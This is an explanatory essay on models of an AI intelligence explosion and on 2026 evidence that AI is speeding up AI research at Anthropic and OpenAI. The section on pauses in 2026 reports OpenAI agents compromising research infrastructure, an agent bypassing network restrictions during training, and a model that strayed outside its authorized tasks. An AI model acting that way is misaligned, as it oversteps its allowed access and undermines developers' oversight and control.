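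x = K^r

where r, the returns parameter, is the number of times performance doubles when total effort doubles. Each doubling of x then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one. If machines do the research and their capacity doubles with x, there are twice as many researchers for that work, so the next doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. This is less than 1 if r is greater than 1. In Kurzweil's model r is exactly 1, which is why his loop alone gives only ordinary exponential growth.

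Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with machine researchers that each write one paper a month. The first two papers double their efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers instead of one. If the next doublings take 6 papers and then 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 papers and then 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but r is about 0.63 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

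The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 35% longer | 32-fold gain after 10 months, slowing |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 32-fold gain after 5 months, steady |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 37% shorter | Infinite after 2.7 months |

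Solomonoff's second equation becomes

d(ln x)/dt = A · c · x^(−1/r)

The new factor lowers the growth rate as computing improves. His original equation omits this factor, which is equivalent to assuming that r is infinite. With R = 0.1, computing reaches infinity after 14.6 years if r is 5 and after 25.8 years if r is 2, compared with 11 years in the original equation. If r is 1, computing only grows exponentially, doubling about every five years. Diminishing returns can therefore delay or prevent an explosion, depending on how fast they diminish.

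### What Moore's law implies about r

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the pace of Moore's law with the research effort behind it. Thorstad cites their finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip in two years therefore took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

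That is a steep decline, but it implies a high r. Over 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times while yearly research effort doubled only 4.2 times, so r was about 5. If r had been 1, research effort would have had to grow about three-million-fold, as transistor counts did, instead of 18-fold. Forethought's estimates, based on the cost of computing, are similar, at about 7 for hardware in general and 5 for GPUs, but it warns that they may be somewhat too high.

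The speed of a single line of thought seems to have a much lower r than the 5 for transistors. Single-task processor speed has grown by only 9% a year since 2015. If research effort kept growing at its earlier rate of about 7% a year, r for this kind of speed was only about 1.3. This estimate is rough because chip makers were also pursuing other goals, such as parallel performance. But it suggests that the returns are much better for running more machine researchers than for running each one faster.

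### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts fish back, so the easy fish are caught first no matter how good the fishermen are. One of his examples from outside computing is drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

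This is a good objection to models in which research never gets harder, but not to the possibility of an explosion. The parameter r already accounts for research getting harder with every round, and growth still accelerates if r stays above 1. Thorstad's own example, Moore's law, gives an r of about 5. He could reply that r was measured in the past and could fall as physical limits approach. Forethought agrees that r must eventually reach zero, and the disagreement is about how much progress happens before then.

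Thorstad also finds that philosophers have offered little evidence for the growth they assume. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater design ability led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but couldn't have done his work.

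He extends his criticism of Solomonoff's model to Bostrom's 2014 model, in which intelligence doubles after 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. Bostrom assumed that a constant research effort had doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, but Bloom and colleagues showed that the effort behind chips was not constant.

His objection that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power affects the loop at a different point. If research capacity grows as x^s instead of x, the growth rate is proportional to

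x^(s − 1/r)

and it rises only if s is greater than 1/r. With r = 5, s has to exceed 0.2, so ten times the computing must produce at least 1.6 times as much research. With r = 1.4, it must produce at least 5.2 times as much. If research capacity grows only with the logarithm of computing power, the growth rate eventually falls for any finite r, and there is no explosion.

The best reply is that ten times the computing can run ten times as many copies of a researcher, even if no single copy can become much smarter. People in large groups duplicate each other's work, but values of r estimated from growing human research communities already include some of that waste. A sudden tenfold increase in researchers could waste more. Solomonoff expected machines to waste less, because the parts of a large machine could share their ideas completely, whereas scientists have to put theirs into words.

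Thorstad's remaining objections concern bottlenecks, the limits of physics and the burden of proof. He argues that claims of extraordinary growth need extraordinary evidence, which is reasonable when the claim is that machines will become thousands of times more intelligent than people. But the assumption that nothing will speed up needs evidence too. Yudkowsky argues this with an extreme case, asking whether researchers who thought a million times as fast as people would still need a year and a half to develop their next generation of chips.

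### Yudkowsky and Hanson on which evidence counts

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the possible outcomes with a number k, the return on thinking reinvested in self-improvement. He uses the analogy of a nuclear reactor, where k is the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, and the reaction dies out if k is less than 1. An AI whose improvements return only the logarithm of the work invested would likewise soon stop improving. With k slightly above 1, growth would resemble that of the world economy, and with k far above 1, intelligence would grow explosively.

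He doesn't think we can tell which case applies from a single historical curve. Chess ratings rise with the logarithm of computing power, while chips have improved faster than the investment in them. Human evolution didn't need ten times as long for each step as for the one before. He wants a model of the underlying causes that fits all of these facts.

Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's law continuing at the old pace after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips would grow as fast as the machines improved. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. In the models above, they would match only if r were exactly 1.

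Hanson prefers what psychologists call the outside view, which predicts an event from similar past events rather than from its inner workings. He counts four earlier jumps in the pace of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing and size, he estimated in 2008 that another jump was likely within a century and would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. He pictures the cause as an economy of copied human minds running on computers. He distrusts new abstractions, such as returns on thinking, until they prove useful in cases where people can check them.

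Yudkowsky replies that people who take the outside view choose different comparisons and get different answers. Kurzweil compares the future with Moore's law, Hanson compares it with farming, and one online critic compares it with failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky also objects that Hanson's model includes only growth in the number of minds and leaves out faster, larger and better-designed ones, which he expects to matter more. He argues that a hundred people working for a year can't replace ten people working for ten years, and that no number of chimpanzees can replace a human researcher. Hanson answers that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he considers it negligible, and that every model has to leave some out.

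Yudkowsky admits that his approach gives only vague predictions. Hanson's approach gives numbers, but they rest on four events, and no one measured growth rates during the earliest of them. The returns parameter r partly meets both sides' demands, because it describes a cause of growth and researchers can estimate it from records of past research. Both men expect growth far beyond anything in recent history. Even Hanson's cautious method implies that the economy would double at least 12 times in a year.

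### A software loop on a fixed number of chips

Forethought asks what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing when AI systems could do all AI research. AI could then speed up its own improvement only through better software. Developers could run copies of a finished system on the computing power used to train it. Forethought estimates that this would have been enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading system in early 2025, and it expects the number to reach many millions within a few years.

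Each copy might contribute little at first. If a system needs thousands of seconds of computation for work that takes an expert one second, ten million copies equal only a few thousand experts. Better software would soon reduce the computation needed. Forethought thinks the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months today, and its rough guess is that the doubling time could at first fall to a month or two. This jump comes from the larger workforce and could happen whatever r is, but r determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

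To estimate r for software, Forethought compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort in several fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimization under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (likely range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Amount of data needed to learn by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
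| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these figures come from Epoch AI. The last is Forethought's own rough calculation, which divides a median yearly improvement of 28% by the roughly 7% yearly growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees.

Forethought gives image recognition the most weight, then adjusts for gains that aren't in the data. Improvements in how people use a trained model multiply the gains from better training, which could as much as double r. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency could double it again. After these adjustments, Forethought's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

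Researchers in all these fields had more and more computing power for experiments as the fields improved. For a fixed supply of chips, Forethought lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2, which means that progress could either accelerate or slow down. Halving image recognition's 1.4 to account for the fixed supply gives 0.7, and progress slows. Doubling the result to account for missing gains brings it back to 1.4, and progress accelerates. Neither adjustment comes from a direct measurement, so the estimate shows that a software explosion is possible but not that it is likely.

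Forethought gives several reasons why fixed computing power might not hold back research much. More efficient programs let each experiment use less computation. Small models can also help predict how larger ones will behave. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Machine researchers could also plan experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. But Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured progress in language models came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. If that pattern is typical, researchers who can't increase the scale of training will find fewer such gains, and r will be nearer the low end of the range.

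Training time is another possible limit, because the largest runs take months. If a method makes training 30 times as efficient, developers can use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train with ten times the effective compute. As long as each run is shorter than the last by a constant factor, the total time stays finite however many runs there are. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it, though developers would give up some capability in every round to save time.

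### Why factories slow the loop down

The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, shows why delays matter as much as returns. Each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more (k = 1.0006), and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. According to Yudkowsky, the reaction was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without that delay, the same k would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. He expects AI to grow fastest through improvements it can use at once, without waiting for new chip factories.

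Better software fits this description, since a company can install a new program on the chips it already has. Better hardware doesn't, because researchers have to design a new chip, engineers have to build or refit a factory, and the factory has to produce enough chips to replace the old ones.

Suppose that each doubling in Yudkowsky's series needs one additional year for manufacturing, however fast the researchers think. The doublings then take 3 years, 2 years, 1.5 years and so on, and growth settles into an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of one year. A thousandfold gain takes 14 years instead of four. Any fixed delay has this effect, which is Amdahl's law applied to growth. Growth would be explosive again only if each generation of machines also built its factories faster than the last.

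The hardware loop therefore has high returns but long delays. The software loop is faster, but its returns are lower and less certain. Hardware gains are also limited. If conventional silicon can become only about 200 times as efficient, its efficiency can double fewer than eight more times, whatever r was before.

In practice both loops would run together. If machines do the research on both, the two values of r add up, so a software r of 0.7 and a hardware r of 5 would easily exceed the threshold of 1 if there were no delays. If people alone controlled the growth of hardware, software would keep improving even with an r below 1, because new chips would keep adding machine researchers. Software would settle into exponential growth at r / (1 − r) times the growth rate of the chip supply, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. With r = 0.7 and 49% more computing every year, software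 would improve about 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than the 2.8-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models when people did the research.

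## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If the feedback described by these models has begun, AI systems should be doing a growing share of the research at AI companies and improving faster as a result. If the feedback is strong, progress should keep accelerating even if the companies stop hiring and buying chips. By late 2026, there was plenty of evidence that AI's share of the research was rising, and some evidence of faster progress at one company, Anthropic. Nobody can yet check whether progress would keep accelerating without more staff and chips, because the leading developers keep adding both.

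### A larger share at the same pace

Suppose Claude, Anthropic's AI model, does 26% of a laboratory's research. If people do correspondingly less, the laboratory's total output stays the same. If people do as much as before, their work makes up 74% of the new total, so output grows to 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times the old amount. A gain of more than 35% would require the people to become more productive too.

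More research also doesn't necessarily bring faster results. Under Amdahl's law, as some steps speed up, the others increasingly limit the overall pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become such a limit at Anthropic.

Research also gets harder as a field advances, an effect measured by the returns parameter r. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, yet Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. If AI only supplies the extra effort needed to maintain that rate, its share of the research will rise but progress will not speed up.

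### What the developers count

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its programs in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts routine code the same as code that carries an important idea. It would also rise if Claude wrote longer programs than people do.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so rating errors could distort the trend.

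Anthropic also tested judgment, the part of research likely to stay with people longest. A model and a researcher each chose the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing one good step is easier than choosing a research program that takes months to produce results.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would make Anthropic indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post considers that very unlikely.

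METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The reasons included its sample size, its framing, and earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If Anthropic as a whole had sped up that much, it would be making a year's worth of its earlier progress every month, and no other measurement shows a speedup nearly that large.

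OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor.

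Agents would be doing 76% of the work if an hour of their time were worth as much as an hour of a researcher's, but their running time counts whether or not the result is useful. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

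OpenAI doesn't claim that its research has sped up as much as these numbers have grown. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, for example, but the company also had far more chips than in 2025.

### Eight times the code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that if each line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output under all the standard economic models he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

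A comment on Kwa's note shows why the code count is hard to interpret. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work that every project requires. Even instant coding could then only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold rise means either that more code can partly replace the other work, or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. Kwa's assumption rules out the second explanation, but another commenter describes something like it. He can now test more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

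### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of a faster pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). From mid-August to late October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on computing, staffing, AI use and unreleased models. METR also held about 15 interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

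METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

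That interval leaves out uncertainty about the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a factor of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

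Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reservations from METR. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, so that does not explain the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

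This attribution is harder to accept for the whole period because the index started rising faster in October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026. METR accepts that other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It was also told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and the share of research that Claude leads would not include that help. A growing contribution from AI during 2026 fits both facts, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80% figure.

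Outsiders can't check much of the rest either, because Anthropic used its right to redact the report to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

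Anthropic had earlier been more cautious in public. In its August risk report, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

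In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

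### What happens when outsiders judge the research

Having experts judge finished research avoids the problems of self-reports and benchmarks. If AI could already do most of a researcher's job, experts should often accept its results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

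Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the result fits OpenAI's account, in which agents write code and run experiments while people decide what is worth doing. It is also consistent with METR's finding, since an agent that can't produce an acceptable paper alone can still save its user many hours.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam doubted that an explosion was under way and read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's post reports that agents' success rates generally rose from January to July on the tasks its researchers gave them. But the researchers chose these tasks and may have learned which ones agents do well. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, so Naam's reading is a fair warning against relying on usage data. However, he wrote before METR published its assessment,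 which included models the public had not seen.

### How strong the loop has to be

Even a doubled pace need not feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff, training computation or other outside inputs. In their main calculation, this requires

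(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Each response is a ratio of percentages. For example, if 1% more ability adds 2% to research effort, the response is 2. The return to research is the parameter r from the previous section.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds if each additional point of AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the gains AI engineers report that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents launched. At 14 points a year, research productivity would grow 3.3-fold a year with 9% per point, compared with about sevenfold at the 15% threshold. They conclude that the loop isn't strong enough yet, but they see evidence that it is strengthening and don't rule out a self-sustaining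 acceleration in the near future.

They call this a rough calculation. It relies mainly on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts, so if engineers overestimate their gains, 9% overstates the strength of the loop. The threshold is uncertain too, because developers haven't published how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, or what share of technical advances comes from AI.

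Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, overall efficiency could at most double. Progress would surge and then slow down, unless AI became able to improve the other process too.

An acceleration could also be confined to narrow abilities, such as optimizing programs, where a computer can check the result. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it is consistent with either a narrow or a broad acceleration.

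### The case that the trends lag behind

People who expect a fast takeoff can reply that published trends show the state of research many months ago, because researchers have to develop a method before a long training run can use it, and the company then tests the model before release. In February 2026 Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research, so people must have led most of the work behind the models released that spring.

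METR's data partly support this. According to Infobae, the technical report on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7-fold, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. A yearly average can also hide a recent surge. If progress ran at the old pace for six months and at three times that pace for the next six, the average would be twice the old pace.

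The lag can explain flat trends only for so long. If AI has sped up research as much as METR thinks, and if other developers have gained as much as Anthropic, models released in 2027 should raise the public index by clearly more than 14 points a year. But a faster rise wouldn't show that AI caused it. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and attributed this to models that reason before answering. People invented that method, so one good idea can speed up progress without AI accelerating its own development.

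### Pauses in 2026

Developers also choose how fast to go. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

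OpenAI paused training of its top models again in September after an agent got past network restrictions during training, the Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

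A pause on one model doesn't necessarily stop research. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security for its GPT-6 Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing assigned to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

Leading figures at both companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wanted mandatory safety rules. If developers act on these calls, public trends could flatten while the feedback loop inside the companies remains strong. Holding back a finished model has a similar effect, because the public index doesn't include the progress made in that model. Forecasters will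 therefore need internal data like METR's to distinguish a weak feedback loop from a deliberate delay.

### When research might be automated

Forecasts of automated research differ partly because they describe different events. The earliest dates below come from the writer Benjamin Todd, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his odds in May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and skilled forecasters in April and May. In September, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers.

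| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027 |
| Todd | Research at Anthropic is almost fully automated | Plausibly the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 (a goal) |
| Clark | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Paper reported by Exame | AI can do research projects that take months | Mid-2028 |
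| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (median expert), 2047 (median superforecaster), if before 2100 |

Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's data on its own research, and the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures, 1% and 26%, reaches 90% around the end of 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 90% by about February 2027. Neither curve allows for the last tasks being the hardest to automate. Todd had judged in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

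According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall soon because it hasn't seen progress level off so far. METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data for the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

Cunningham and colleagues give reasons for later dates. Better algorithms have historically depended on growing computing power, and shortages of electricity or capital could slow that growth. Politicians could also restrict the use of AI in research even after it becomes technically possible.

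Todd's dates and the institute's much later ones could both be right, because the institute's refer to a far more demanding event. AI could automate most AI research years before it outperformed professionals in law, management and every other office job, especially if its fastest gains are in work that a computer can check. The institute has also said that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.
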